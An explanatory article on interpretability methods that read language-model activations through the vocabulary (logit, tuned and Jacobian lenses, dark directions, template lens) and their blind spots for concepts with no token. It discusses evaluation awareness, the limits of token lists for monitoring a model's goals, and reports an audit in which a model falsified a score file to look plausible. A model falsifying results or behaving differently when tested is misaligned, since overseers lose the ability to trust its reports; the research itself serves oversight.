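# Interpreting internal concepts that have no word in the output vocabulary

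## How an internal concept can lack a word

A language model is a neural network that reads text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. These pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words, and each model can read and write only the tokens in a fixed list, its vocabulary. Between reading and writing, the model computes with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers encode.

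Some of a model's internal concepts have an obvious token. When Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", its internal vectors encode "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). But a model can also encode a goal, a plan, or the recognition that someone is testing it, and usually no single token names these. An internal concept with no entry in the model's vocabulary is non-lexical. Such concepts are harder to find than "spider" because the most convenient readout of a model's internal state is a list of tokens.

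### From tokens to vectors and back

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, set out the architecture in a few equations. An embedding matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the model begins by looking up the vector for each token of its input. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions in the text, and the feed-forward block transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither block overwrites what it receives. Each computes a change and adds it:

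x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

The running vector x is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position is an activation. Each block only adds to the stream, so an activation is the starting vector plus the outputs of all the blocks so far (the equations leave out some rescaling steps). After the last layer, the unembedding matrix multiplies the residual stream to produce one score per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities.

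The vocabulary constrains the residual stream at its two ends. The stream encodes little more than the current token at the first layer, and it encodes the prediction of the next token at the last layer. The architecture doesn't force the layers in between to store information in a form that matches any token.

It is a little surprising, then, that token lists reveal anything about the middle layers. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, offers an explanation. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" along with much else, before it is clear whether anyone will ask about sport. In many texts the model does later output "basketball", so over training the internal vector for the concept tends to line up with the vector that produces the token. If this is right, it also suggests that token lists should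 fail for concepts that the model uses often but never has to output as one token, because training would not align their vectors with a token's vector in this way.

### Concepts as directions

The talk of a "vector for basketball" rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its appeal to a finding from 2013 about word vectors: subtracting the vector for "queen" from that for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". One direction, in other words, stands for gender. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) puts the hypothesis in its simplest form: an activation is the sum of the vectors of the concepts it encodes. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026),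 in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, add a strength for each concept:

activation = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

Here each a is a fixed direction that represents a concept, and each z measures how strongly that concept is present in the current text. For any given text nearly all the z's are zero, because most concepts, such as tax law in a sentence about dogs, are absent.

The hypothesis is false as a claim about every concept, and Lee and colleagues collect counterexamples. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle and the numbers used in addition along a spiral. Country–capital pairs fit a linear relation but company–CEO pairs do not, apparently because countries and their capitals occur together more often in the training text. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that a concept's direction can also drift between layers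 or languages. The weaker claim, that some concepts are directions, is well supported but almost impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to state the model, layer, concept and dataset each time they make the claim, which is not current practice. The number of papers using the phrase rose from 2 in 2022 to 447 in 2025, and many of them assume the hypothesis to justify a tool. Most tools for finding non-lexical concepts rely on the same assumption.

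A vector of d numbers has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, and a language model must represent far more than d concepts. The proposed solution is superposition, in which the model uses many directions that are nearly at right angles. The slight overlap between these directions causes interference. Projecting the activation onto a reading vector b_i to measure concept i gives z_i plus a small contribution from every other active concept whose direction overlaps with b_i. If at most k concepts are active at once and each overlap stays below ε/k, the total error stays below ε.

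Garg and colleagues prove that a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to store m concepts in this way, and that the number cannot be much smaller. The number of concepts that fit therefore grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and doubling the dimensions roughly squares it. If the readout need not be linear, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. They also show that a model can write a concept along one direction and read it along another. Even if the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, a reading vector for "cat" still works perfectly as long as it is at right angles to the direction for "happy".

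*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) treats the directions that represent concepts as words in a dictionary. Put informally, its theorem is that if an efficient dictionary can describe every situation, any dictionary with one word fewer that can still do so must use twice as many words for some situation. The theorem assumes that concepts occur in rich enough combinations, which may not be true of real text. In this theory, economy of description determines which concepts get their own direction. The token vocabulary plays no part, so the mathematics gives no reason to expect the directions to match the tokens.

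### Five kinds of concept without a token

In the mildest case, a concept has a name that takes several tokens. A typical vocabulary has no single token for "black hole" or "prompt injection" (text planted where a model will read it, in order to hijack the model), only tokens for the parts. Gurnee and colleagues read activations with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which ranks tokens by how much an activation promotes them, on average, in present and future output. While Claude Opus 4.5 was reading fabricated search results, the list included "prompt" and "injection" as separate entries, mixed in with "fake", "fraud" and "poison", and the person reading it had to notice that the two belonged together. Words that the vocabulary cuts into fragments are harder to recognize. "Photosynthesis" shows up as "phot", and "blackmail" as "black", which can be mistaken for the color. Numbers can also lack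 a token of their own. Many models give each digit a separate token, so an intermediate result of twenty-two has no single token, though according to the review it probably has a direction. Whether models keep an inner lexicon of such multi-token names is an empirical question, and the evidence belongs with the methods that read out phrases.

Other concepts are spread thinly over many loosely related tokens. To capture evaluation awareness (a model's internal recognition that its situation is a test) in one scenario, Gurnee and colleagues had to assemble 28 tokens, including "fake", "fictional", "benchmark", "mock", "dummy" and fragments such as "hypoth". Each of these also fits situations unrelated to testing, such as a conversation about a novel. They conjecture that a model may hold some abstract concepts as a single direction that touches many tokens weakly, so that none of them ranks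 high enough for anyone to notice. They did observe that one idea can occupy many token directions at once. After a model had read a few words from a list of animals, nearly all 80 words on the list appeared in the readout, including those it had not reached yet.

Some internal vectors seem to encode an instruction for a computation, such as "give the opposite", whereas most concepts encode a thing or a property. Researchers have extracted such directions, called function vectors, and tested them by intervention. Vocabulary tokens may hint at which computation is involved. When Sonnet 4.5 had to supply the antonym of the Chinese word for "small", the token "opposite" appeared in the middle layers before "big" did. But such a token only names the relation, so it doesn't show whether the model is applying it or has merely encountered the word.

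A better example comes from Qwen 3.6 27B, a Chinese model whose vocabulary has single tokens for whole Chinese phrases. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes experiments, done with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, that found tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence" in the readout at ambiguous places, such as the line break after what turns out to be a line of verse. Pushing the activations away from these tokens' directions made the model more likely to miss the ambiguity. The model normally recognised the pun in the remark that a boiled egg every morning is hard to beat, but in the altered run it praised the egg's nutritional value. The evidence is preliminary, because the researchers chose the prompts by hand and removing the directions outright had little effect. English-centred models may well run the same computation, but a token list from such a model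 could not show it, because English has no single token for "what does it mean".

Some concepts that lack a word are low-level bookkeeping. Gurnee and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. They then measured how sharply each feature peaks on a small set of tokens. A feature for numeric limits and ranges scored 20.9, and its top tokens were forms of one word in more than one language, including "limits", "Limit" and "lím". A feature for the loop variable in a countdown loop scored 0.3, and its top tokens had no apparent connection with loops. Features for the first digit of a page range in a citation and for section headers in academic papers scored about as low. Even in the layer where sharply peaked features were most common, they made up only about 15% of the dictionary,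 excluding those that simply promote the next token. Low-level bookkeeping dominated the rest, and people can describe such features adequately in a sentence. The percentage is rough because sparse autoencoders divide activations imperfectly, but it suggests that most of what a model represents, by count, has no token, and that most of this is of no interest to anyone looking for goals.

Finally, a model may represent something for which people have no word either. This might be a regularity in web text that helps prediction but that no one has had reason to notice. Confirmed examples are hard to give. The nearest thing to evidence in Gurnee and colleagues is a remark that the top tokens at some layers and positions made no sense to them. They could not tell whether this was noise in the method, a concept that lacks a single-token name, or real content they had failed to recognise.

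### When the word exists and the readout still misses it

A concept can have a suitable token and still not appear in a token list, because the model's working representation of the concept is not aligned with that token's direction. This problem is different from the others but easy to confuse with them.

Tense is the clearest case. When a sentence was in the past tense, a tense detector built directly from activations read six standard deviations higher, but the token "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. Line length is similar. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a passage and break its lines at the right column with no number tokens in the J-lens readout. When it was asked for the length of a line, it answered 46, and number tokens appeared in the readout at twenty positions in the prompt. The model had the information both times, but only the question brought it into a form that the lens could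 detect.

The case of small integers is less clear. Gurnee and colleagues swapped one token's direction for another's inside the model and checked whether the answer changed to match. It did in 42 of 48 trials with countries, but in none with number words. Either the model computes with small integers somewhere the lens does not reach, or it represents them along directions other than those of "three" and "four", and the experiment cannot show which.

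Adding phrases to the lens's vocabulary would help with "prompt injection" but not with "past". When a concept is missing from a token list, a reader can't tell from the list alone whether the concept is absent from the model, present without a token, or present in another format.

### Why goals, plans and situational awareness matter most

AI safety researchers are less concerned with reading a loop variable than with reading a model's goals, its next actions, and how it represents its own situation, because these bear on how it will behave when no one is checking. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the test results reveal little about its behaviour elsewhere.

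Some of this is now visible in the reasoning models write out before they answer. The review argues that this will not last because, although hard tasks still force models to write down their intermediate steps, models can do more steps internally as they improve, including the ones an overseer would most want to see.

Single tokens also tend to describe goals and plans badly. The lens finds a plan to end a line of verse on "fight", which one token can describe, but a plan to falsify a score file and make the numbers look plausible is a relation between several things. When Claude Opus 4.6 did this in an audit, the lens showed "manipulation" and "realistic" while the model edited the file. An auditor with the transcript can put these together, but from the two words alone it would be hard to tell who is manipulating what, or whether the model is doing it or noticing it. Gurnee and colleagues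 make the general point with a readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight", which does not indicate how the three are connected.

They therefore do not claim that watching token lists is enough to catch a misaligned model. A plan whose central concept has no single-token name may not show up clearly in the lists, and a bad habit that training has reinforced enough may run as an automatic routine that never enters the readable part of the activations. The second problem would remain even if the vocabulary had a token for every concept.

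### Three questions to ask of a method

Probes, small classifiers that take a network's activations as input, require researchers to guess the concept in advance. Lee and colleagues recount a 2023 experiment on a network trained on records of games of Othello, a board game. Probes trained to detect whether a square held a black or a white disc reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes trained on the same network to detect whether the disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. From the first result alone, one might have concluded that the network had no clean representation of the board. A lens doesn't require researchers to guess the concept, but the vocabulary determines in advance which concepts can appear.

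A further question is whether the method shows that the model uses the concept. Lee and colleagues separate two claims that the literature often conflates: that a linear function of the activation predicts the concept, with an error below a stated tolerance on a stated set of texts, and that changing this part of the activation changes the output in the corresponding way. A probe can establish the first claim but not the second, and the first can hold without the second. For example, when Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, its activations carried a direction for the token "Spanish" whatever the task. Replacing that direction with the one for "French" changed the model's answer when it was asked which language the passage was in, but when the task was to continue the text, the model still wrote fluent Spanish.

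A method that finds an internal concept may not reveal what the concept means. Researchers name a probe after the labels they chose, but the network may be tracking something that merely correlates with those labels. A sparse autoencoder returns directions without names, so someone must read the texts that activate each one and propose a description. Some methods generate a description in sentences directly from the activation. This could suit a concept with no token, but these methods can also confabulate, that is, produce plausible statements that the activation does not support.

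## Projecting activations onto the vocabulary

The easiest way to interpret an activation from a language model's middle layers is to treat it as if it came from the last layer and multiply it by the model's unembedding matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and researchers read the highest-scoring tokens as a description of the activation. Methods built on this idea are called lenses. A lens needs no labelled examples and no guess about what the activation contains, so it is a sensible first step even in a search for concepts that no token names. But it is hard to tell when the activation contains something that the highest-scoring tokens don't reflect.

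### The logit lens

The logit lens comes from *interpreting GPT* (2020), a post by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist. A logit is a token's score before the softmax. If h is an activation, W_U the unembedding matrix, and norm the rescaling that the model applies just before unembedding, then

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

The post applied this to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 48 layers, vectors of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The earliest layers often gave nonsense. Later layers gave words of roughly the right kind, then refined them into the final prediction. For example, one text continued "GPT-3, an" with "autoregressive", and the intermediate guesses for that word included "enormous" and "massive".

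This method could have failed, because a network could perform the same computation while rotating its vectors at every layer, and the unembedding matrix would then turn every middle layer into gibberish. nostalgebraist explains that blocks only add to the residual stream, so the coordinates tend to stay the same unless there is some reason for them to change. Training also penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over one big one. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) write the model's final vector as h plus everything the later blocks add to it, and note that the logit lens sets all of those additions to zero.

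This is a bad assumption for some models. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, two open models, Belrose and colleagues found that the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens was biased toward some tokens whatever the text. Averaged over many texts, its token distribution differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits. One cause is what they call representational drift, in which the model may represent the same information differently at different layers.

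### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues correct for drift by training a small translator for each layer, consisting of a matrix A and an offset b:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A h + b))

Training the tuned lens leaves the model unchanged and adjusts A and b to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's final prediction. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The tuned lens works on models where the logit lens fails, has much less bias, and predicts the output better at every depth. The sequence of its predictions from layer to layer can also be used to separate prompt-injection attacks from ordinary inputs, often with near-perfect accuracy.

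However, the translator is trained to predict the model's final answer. This target is right for studying how early the model settles on its next token, but wrong for finding a plan or a fact the model computed on the way to its answer.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues, replaces the trained translator with a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that measures how much each number in an output changes when each number in an input changes very slightly. Here the input is the activation h at some layer and position t, and the output is the final-layer vector at the same or a later position t′.

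J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over prompts, positions t and all t′ ≥ t

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

Each layer has its own J. To compute it, researchers run the model on passages of text, backpropagate from each coordinate of the final layer, and average the resulting derivatives. Gurnee and colleagues used a thousand passages of 128 tokens. If J is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens. Each token's row of W_U J is its J-lens vector, the direction in activation space that disposes the model to say that token.

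On a single prompt, the Jacobian mixes the model's general tendency to express a concept with how it uses that concept in that text. Averaging over prompts keeps the general part. Averaging over later positions brings in words that the model may output eventually but not next, such as "basketball" after "Michael Jordan". Neel Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* points out that versions of the J-lens restricted to one position only mildly outperform the logit lens in the reviewed paper's quantitative tests, so most of the measured gain comes from the later positions.

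Pairs of positions also contribute very unevenly to the average. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly each position influences each later one in the open model Qwen3-8B, and found that a small share of the pairs accounts for most of the total influence. These pairs mainly link a position to itself or a neighbour, or involve one of a few positions that influence many others or are influenced by many. When they built J from only the strongest 20% of pairs, average recall of intermediate concepts over six tasks rose from the ordinary J-lens's 18.7 to 22.1, although it did not improve on multi-step factual questions. With only the strongest 1%, average recall fell to 16.5.

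### Why a trained predictor skips to the answer

On a prompt where the model must identify Mars to answer "red", the J-lens list goes from "color" to "Mars" to "red" across successive layers. The tuned lens ranks "red" first from 38% of the way through the model, earlier than the other two lenses do. It also lists "Mars" at some layers, but below predictions of the output.

Nanda explains the difference by what each method estimates. A fitted translator predicts the final layer's contents from an earlier layer's activations. If those activations represent Mars, the prediction includes everything the later layers usually infer from Mars. A derivative estimates what would change if the model represented Mars slightly more strongly, and so small an increase doesn't set off any further inference.

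Suppose the strength of "Mars" is 0 in half of all texts and 1 in the other half, and a later layer writes "red" at strength 1 whenever "Mars" exceeds 0.5. A line fitted to these data has slope 1, so the fitted translator turns "Mars" into "red". But moving "Mars" from 0 to 0.01, or from 1 to 1.01, doesn't change "red", so the average derivative is 0. The residual stream also carries "Mars" to the final layer, and the Jacobian includes this effect. The J-lens therefore shows "Mars" until the model has computed "red".

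Yan and colleagues give a theorem that limits when this explanation applies. If the activations follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), the average Jacobian of a function equals the slope of the best-fitting linear map. In the made-up case, a bell curve would put some texts right at the threshold where "red" switches on, and the very steep slopes there would raise the average to match the fitted line. Nanda's explanation therefore doesn't hold for derivatives in general. It depends on the model's activations being far from Gaussian, which is plausible because most concepts are absent from most texts.

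The two lenses differ in other ways too. The tuned lens learns only the prediction at the current position, whereas the J-lens also counts later ones. The J-lens's derivative holds the rest of the context fixed, while the tuned lens's fitted translator picks up anything in the context that tends to accompany the activation. Because the lenses differ in all these ways at once, comparing them can't show how much each difference contributes.

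Gurnee and colleagues removed the offset b from the tuned lens and found that, in the first third of the model, its readouts were then almost the same as the logit lens's. Since b is the same for every text, the tuned lens's advantage at these depths comes from a good average guess, not from the activation.

### An example with three tokens

A model with three tokens and three-dimensional activations is enough to show what a lens can miss. Ignore normalisation, and let the rows of the unembedding matrix be

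token 1: (1, 0, 0)

token 2: (0, 1, 0)

token 3: (−1, −1, 0)

The last column is all zeros, so the third coordinate of an activation doesn't affect any token's score. For the activation (0, 0, 5), the logit lens gives all three tokens a score of 0 and a probability of one third. It would give the same readout for (0, 0, 0).

Suppose that the later layers, on average, add 0.8 of the third coordinate to the first and change nothing else. Then J h = (4, 0, 5), and the scores are 4, 0 and −4. Since e⁴ is about 54.6, the softmax gives the first token 54.6 / (54.6 + 1 + 0.02), or about 98%. The concept was already in the activation, in a coordinate that doesn't affect the scores, and J adds part of it to one that does. The list shows only the token that the concept promotes, and a person has to decide whether that token names the concept.

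If J carries nothing from the third coordinate into the first two, the J-lens is uniform again, and no vocabulary readout that follows the model's own path to its output can detect this activation. A tuned lens might still show a token if the third coordinate accompanied that token in the training text, but this would be a correlation. J can lack this connection for two reasons. The later layers may never use the coordinate to choose words. Or they may add 0.8 times the coordinate to the first one in half of all contexts and subtract the same amount in the other half, which averages to zero even though the coordinate affects the output every time. A goal that calls for opposite words in different situations might have this effect.

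### Directions the unembedding barely reads

Real unembedding matrices have many more rows than columns, and they usually map no direction exactly to zero, though they map some very close to it. A singular value decomposition sorts the directions of the residual stream by how much the matrix amplifies each one. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that in the smallest GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, the amplification drops sharply to nearly zero at about the 755th direction. Certain neurons write almost exclusively to the remaining dozen or so directions, which makes the residual stream vector longer without directly changing any token's score. Because the final normalisation divides by the vector's length, the scores then shrink and the model becomes less confident.

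In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) calls the weakest 5% of directions "dark" and finds components of Llama 2 13B whose weights let them write to these directions. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that the weakly read part of the space accounts for a substantial portion of the residual stream's length.

In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) found that the dark directions help determine whether a model relies on the text in front of it or on what it learned in training. They gave Qwen3-8B passages containing a planted fact that contradicts common knowledge, and the model preferred the passage's answer in 88% of cases. This fell to 22% when they shuffled the dark components among text positions at layers 20 to 23, leaving the rest of each vector unchanged apart from a rescaling. A control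 shuffle of other directions, chosen to do the same general damage to the model's predictions, lowered it only to 81%. The dark shuffle barely affected questions that the model answered from memory, such as facts about cities (100% before, 99% after).

The effect is much weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, where the preference for the passage fell from 83% to 65%. Even so, the shuffling experiment is good evidence that a model uses a distinction the logit lens would barely show, because the 205 directions involved hardly change any token's score. The J-lens would show the distinction only if later layers consistently move it into directions that affect token scores more, and the experiment doesn't settle whether they do.

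Dark directions still influence the output. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) changed the final vector of ten models along the weakest 5% of directions and along random ones. The dark changes moved the scores less than random changes of the same length, but they altered the predicted probabilities several times as much on average. Probabilities depend on the differences between scores, and the dark directions account for a large share of the difference between the leading candidates. After "She poured the milk into the", for example, both "cup" and "glass" are likely, so a small shift in the difference between their scores can reverse the prediction, while a large shift shared by all tokens has no effect.

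The effect varied a lot around this average. The dark change altered the prediction more than the random one in only 47 to 68% of documents, depending on the model. Xu's result means that dark content may appear in a token list as a swap between two nearly tied tokens, which is easy to overlook and gives little information about what the content is.

### How the three lenses compare

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts in which the model must work out a known intermediate concept that is in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The sets cover multi-step facts, associations, translation between languages, order of operations in arithmetic, rhymes and typing errors. For each prompt, they chose one position and checked whether the intermediate appeared among the lens's top k tokens at any layer. They combined the results for many values of k into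 one score, which equals 1 for a lens that always ranks the intermediate first.

The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step facts and associations and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and rhymes. In those two sets, the activations came from a full stop or a line break, where the next token carries little information about what the model has worked out. On the multi-step prompts, removing J-lens directions from the activations changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the other lenses' directions, which suggests that J-lens directions are closer to the ones the model uses in its computation.

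The ranking reversed when the lenses were compared on how well they predict the model's next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the J-lens was worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the model. Gurnee and colleagues consider the J-lens's poor prediction a merit. The results on intermediates support them by showing that a lens can predict the answer well but be poor at showing how the model reaches it.

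Which lens to use also depends on the layer. In roughly the first third of the model, none of the three gives meaningful readouts. From about 38% to 58% of the depth, the J-lens recovers intermediates that the logit lens mostly misses. After that, the logit lens gradually recovers more of them, and in the last few layers all three show the next token. The early layers could hold nothing the model could put into words, or the lenses could be unable to read what they hold. Yan and colleagues give some support to the second explanation. They found that replacing the later layers with one averaged linear map produces a larger error the further the layer is from the output, though a large error doesn't show that the layer holds anything to read.

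Gurnee and colleagues chose only intermediates that have a single token, because otherwise there would have been no correct answer to look for. The comparison therefore shows that the J-lens is the best of the three at finding concepts that have a single token, but not how often it gives any sign of non-lexical concepts.

### How much of an activation the J-lens covers

There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions, and enough of them can be combined to produce any activation, so a sum of J-lens vectors is only meaningful if it is short. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that are sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative coefficients. They chose this limit by adding J-lens vectors one at a time and checking how much each improved the approximation of a real activation, compared with random directions. In the middle layers, J-lens vectors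 typically stopped doing better than random ones after about 25.

Twenty-five active vectors can represent fewer than twenty-five concepts, because a single category such as "animals" can occupy dozens of token directions. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the readout contained only about six of them at any point, counting words that appeared at any layer. At a single layer, it contained one or two.

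The active J-lens vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance of the activations beyond what random directions explained. This figure measures how little of an activation the lens covers, not how many concepts lack a token, because most of what a model represents about a concept lies outside the J-space even when the concept has a name. In the same paper, Gurnee and colleagues built directions for ordinary concepts by recording activations as the model prepared to answer "Tell me about" followed by the concept's name, and subtracting the average over a hundred other concepts. Only 6 to 7% of the variance of a typical direction lay in the J-space, although this small part accounts for most of the model's ability to report the concept.

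### Replication on an open model

The original experiments used Anthropic's own models, so independent tests are important. Nanda's team built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 passages of 128 tokens. They wrote new prompts for the lens comparison, suited to this weaker model, and the results were mixed. The translation and typing-error results replicated. Scores on associations were poor, but the dataset allowed only one correct answer, and related words ranked much higher than unrelated ones, so Nanda counts this set as a success. On multi-step facts, the effect at first looked weak but real. However, swapping the answer's direction inside the model then proved more effective than swapping the intermediate concept's, possibly because the facts were too easy and pairs like France and Paris are related in a simple linear way. The rhyme and arithmetic results did not replicate. Nanda thinks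 this could be due to mistakes in the experiment or to the weaker model.

Even so, Nanda is persuaded that the J-lens is better than the logit lens and reads some kind of working memory. Most of the evidence that it is better comes from the original paper, and only part of the pattern has appeared on the open model so far.

Compute is not much of an obstacle to building a J-lens. Each passage requires one backward pass per dimension of the residual stream, but Gurnee and colleagues found that a lens built from ten passages already outperformed the other lenses. Nanda's team used four passages to build one for a 397-billion-parameter model in about an hour on eight GPUs. It did reasonably well on their tests, though they did not check it closely.

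Nanda cautions that an average over general text is a crude way to find a concept's direction, so the lens will miss some concepts and show others that aren't there. Nobody has yet measured how often either happens. Nanda would use the lens to suggest hypotheses about strange behaviour and then test them in other ways. In the case of Claude Opus 4.5 and the fabricated search results, the token list included the idea of a prompt injection, which had not occurred to Nanda on first reading. A clear list is therefore a good reason to investigate further, but a blank or confusing list is much weaker evidence that there is nothing to find.

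### When the token list makes no sense

Gurnee and colleagues considered three causes: noise, the lack of a single-token name, and content the reader fails to recognise. The dark directions and the three-token example suggest a fourth, that the model may use a distinction without ever passing it consistently to the output. Checks exist for all four causes, but none is conclusive.

For noise, one can compare the top token with what chance would produce. Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, gives a threshold for this. With V tokens and d dimensions, some token direction will line up with any vector by accident, and the best accidental match accounts for a fraction of about

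2 ln(2V) / (d + 2 ln(2V))

of the vector's squared length. For Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, this is 0.89%. At layer 5 of Phi-2, "fried" was the top token at the word "dog" in "hot dog", but its share was only 0.6%, so even this sensible-looking result was not clearly above chance. "Delicious", which appeared later in the sentence and at a higher layer, reached 1.9%. It is also worth rebuilding J from a different sample of passages and checking whether the same tokens return, and whether they persist at neighbouring positions and layers. In the first third of the model, noise is the default explanation.

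Sometimes common words fill the list and push out everything else. In the middle layers of Phi-2, the logit lens gives words such as "not", "made" and "more" for both "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was". Tuomi subtracts one activation from the other before applying the unembedding matrix. The words common to both cancel, and the difference shows "delicious" and "crispy" in one direction and "grooming" and "Paw" in the other. The two prompts must match closely, ideally with the same word at the position being read, because a trivial mismatch there can dominate the result. The researcher must also suspect a distinction in advance and write a pair of prompts for it.

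If the concept has no single-token name, such a comparison should bring up a family of loosely related tokens instead of one obvious word. Averaging several comparisons helps bring up relevant tokens. When Tuomi compared "hot dog" with cold, angry, old, pet and stray dogs and averaged the differences, the highest-ranked food word at "dog" rose from 17th to 3rd place in Pythia-1.4B and from 60th to 20th in Qwen2.5-1.5B (counting from zero). Five networks that differed only in their random starting weights all had the same distinction, but their top-ten lists had an overlap of only 0.08. A token family found in one model therefore can't serve as the concept's name in another. Methods that produce phrases or sentences are a sensible next step.

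A reader who doesn't recognise the content behind a list of tokens needs more examples. They can rejoin word fragments, translate foreign tokens, and collect other passages that produce a similar list. Any meaning they propose should then predict which new passages will produce such a list. Nanda suggests giving the top ten tokens from every position to another language model, which can read far more of them than a person can.

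A probe can check for a distinction that doesn't reach the output, because it doesn't depend on the vocabulary. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, where no food word came near the top of the list at "dog", Tuomi trained a probe on ordinary food and animal nouns. It classified the "dog" of "hot dog" as food with a probability of 1.00 and the "dog" of "cold dog" with a probability of 0.00, so the information was present at that position. It also reached the next word, "was", where food words appeared in the list from layer 12. Concluding that a distinction never reaches the output therefore requires reading the later positions too.

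If they are also blank, it helps to measure how much of the difference between two matched activations lies in the dark directions, and to compute the Jacobian for the single prompt instead of the average. If the single-prompt Jacobian carries the difference into token scores and the average one does not, that would mean the distinction affects the output in a way that depends on context. If neither carries it, a longer list of tokens won't help.

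## Reading activations out as phrases and sentences

If a lens's vocabulary has no entry for "blackmail", the lens may return "black" for an activation that encodes that concept, and listing more tokens won't supply the whole word. Researchers have tried giving the lens a vocabulary of words and phrases, or using a language model to describe the activation in sentences. Sentences can show how concepts are connected, but they carry a greater risk of confabulation.

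### Word-like units inside the model

Reading an activation out as a phrase requires the model to have a vector for the whole phrase. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson et al., 2024) gave early evidence that models build such vectors. Tokenisation often splits words without regard to meaning. Llama-2-7b's tokeniser, for example, splits "patrolling" into "pat" and "rolling". Earlier work had shown that models gather information about a name at its last token, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars". To test whether the activation there also records earlier tokens, such as "Star", Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to recover the current token and the ones before it from that activation.

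They found that both the current token and the earlier ones became harder to recover around layer 10 of Llama-2-7b, the opposite of what they expected. The same happened in ordinary words made of several tokens, such as "intermittent". They call this token erasure and suggest that it occurs when the model replaces the fragments with a representation of the whole.

They then looked for units by scoring stretches of text on how strongly each showed erasure. The high-scoring stretches were mostly plausible units, though the method missed many multi-token words. It found more phrases in Llama-3-8b, which has four times as many tokens in its vocabulary, including "tl;dr" and "ugly workaround". Erasure shows that a linear probe can no longer read the parts, but it doesn't prove that a vector for the whole has replaced them.

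Kaplan and colleagues, in *From Tokens to Words* (2024), tested for the whole word more directly. They took the activation at a word's last fragment and fed it back to the model as a single input token. The model could treat it as the complete word, although it had never received such an input in training. They concluded that models keep an inner lexicon larger than the token vocabulary. The same technique can add words to a model's input. So there is good evidence that many names and common words have their own internal vectors, but it's less clear that a long description such as "falsify the score file and make it look realistic" has one.

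### The template lens

The J-lens doesn't extend easily to words of more than one token. The probability that a model outputs "blackmail" depends on what it does after outputting "black", so computing the derivative for the whole word requires sampling the first token and continuing from there. An appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a workaround, the template lens.

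Gurnee and colleagues started with a list of roughly 12,700 common words. For each word w, they had Claude write short passages that lead naturally to w and stop just before it. The passages varied in topic and style and never contained w. The model under study read them, and the researchers averaged its activations at the last position. This average, μ_w, describes the model's typical state when it is about to say w. Two corrections turn it into a direction:

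template(w) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Subtracting μ, the average over the other words, removes whatever all such passages have in common. Multiplying by the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ, called whitening, discounts coordinates that vary a lot regardless of the next word. The small constant λ keeps the inverse stable. Suppose passages leading to "photosynthesis" differ from the average by 2 in one coordinate and by 1 in another. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 0.25, whitening gives 0.5 and 4, ignoring λ. The template therefore relies mainly on the second coordinate, where a difference of 1 is unusual. To read an activation, one projects it onto all the templates for that layer and ranks the words.

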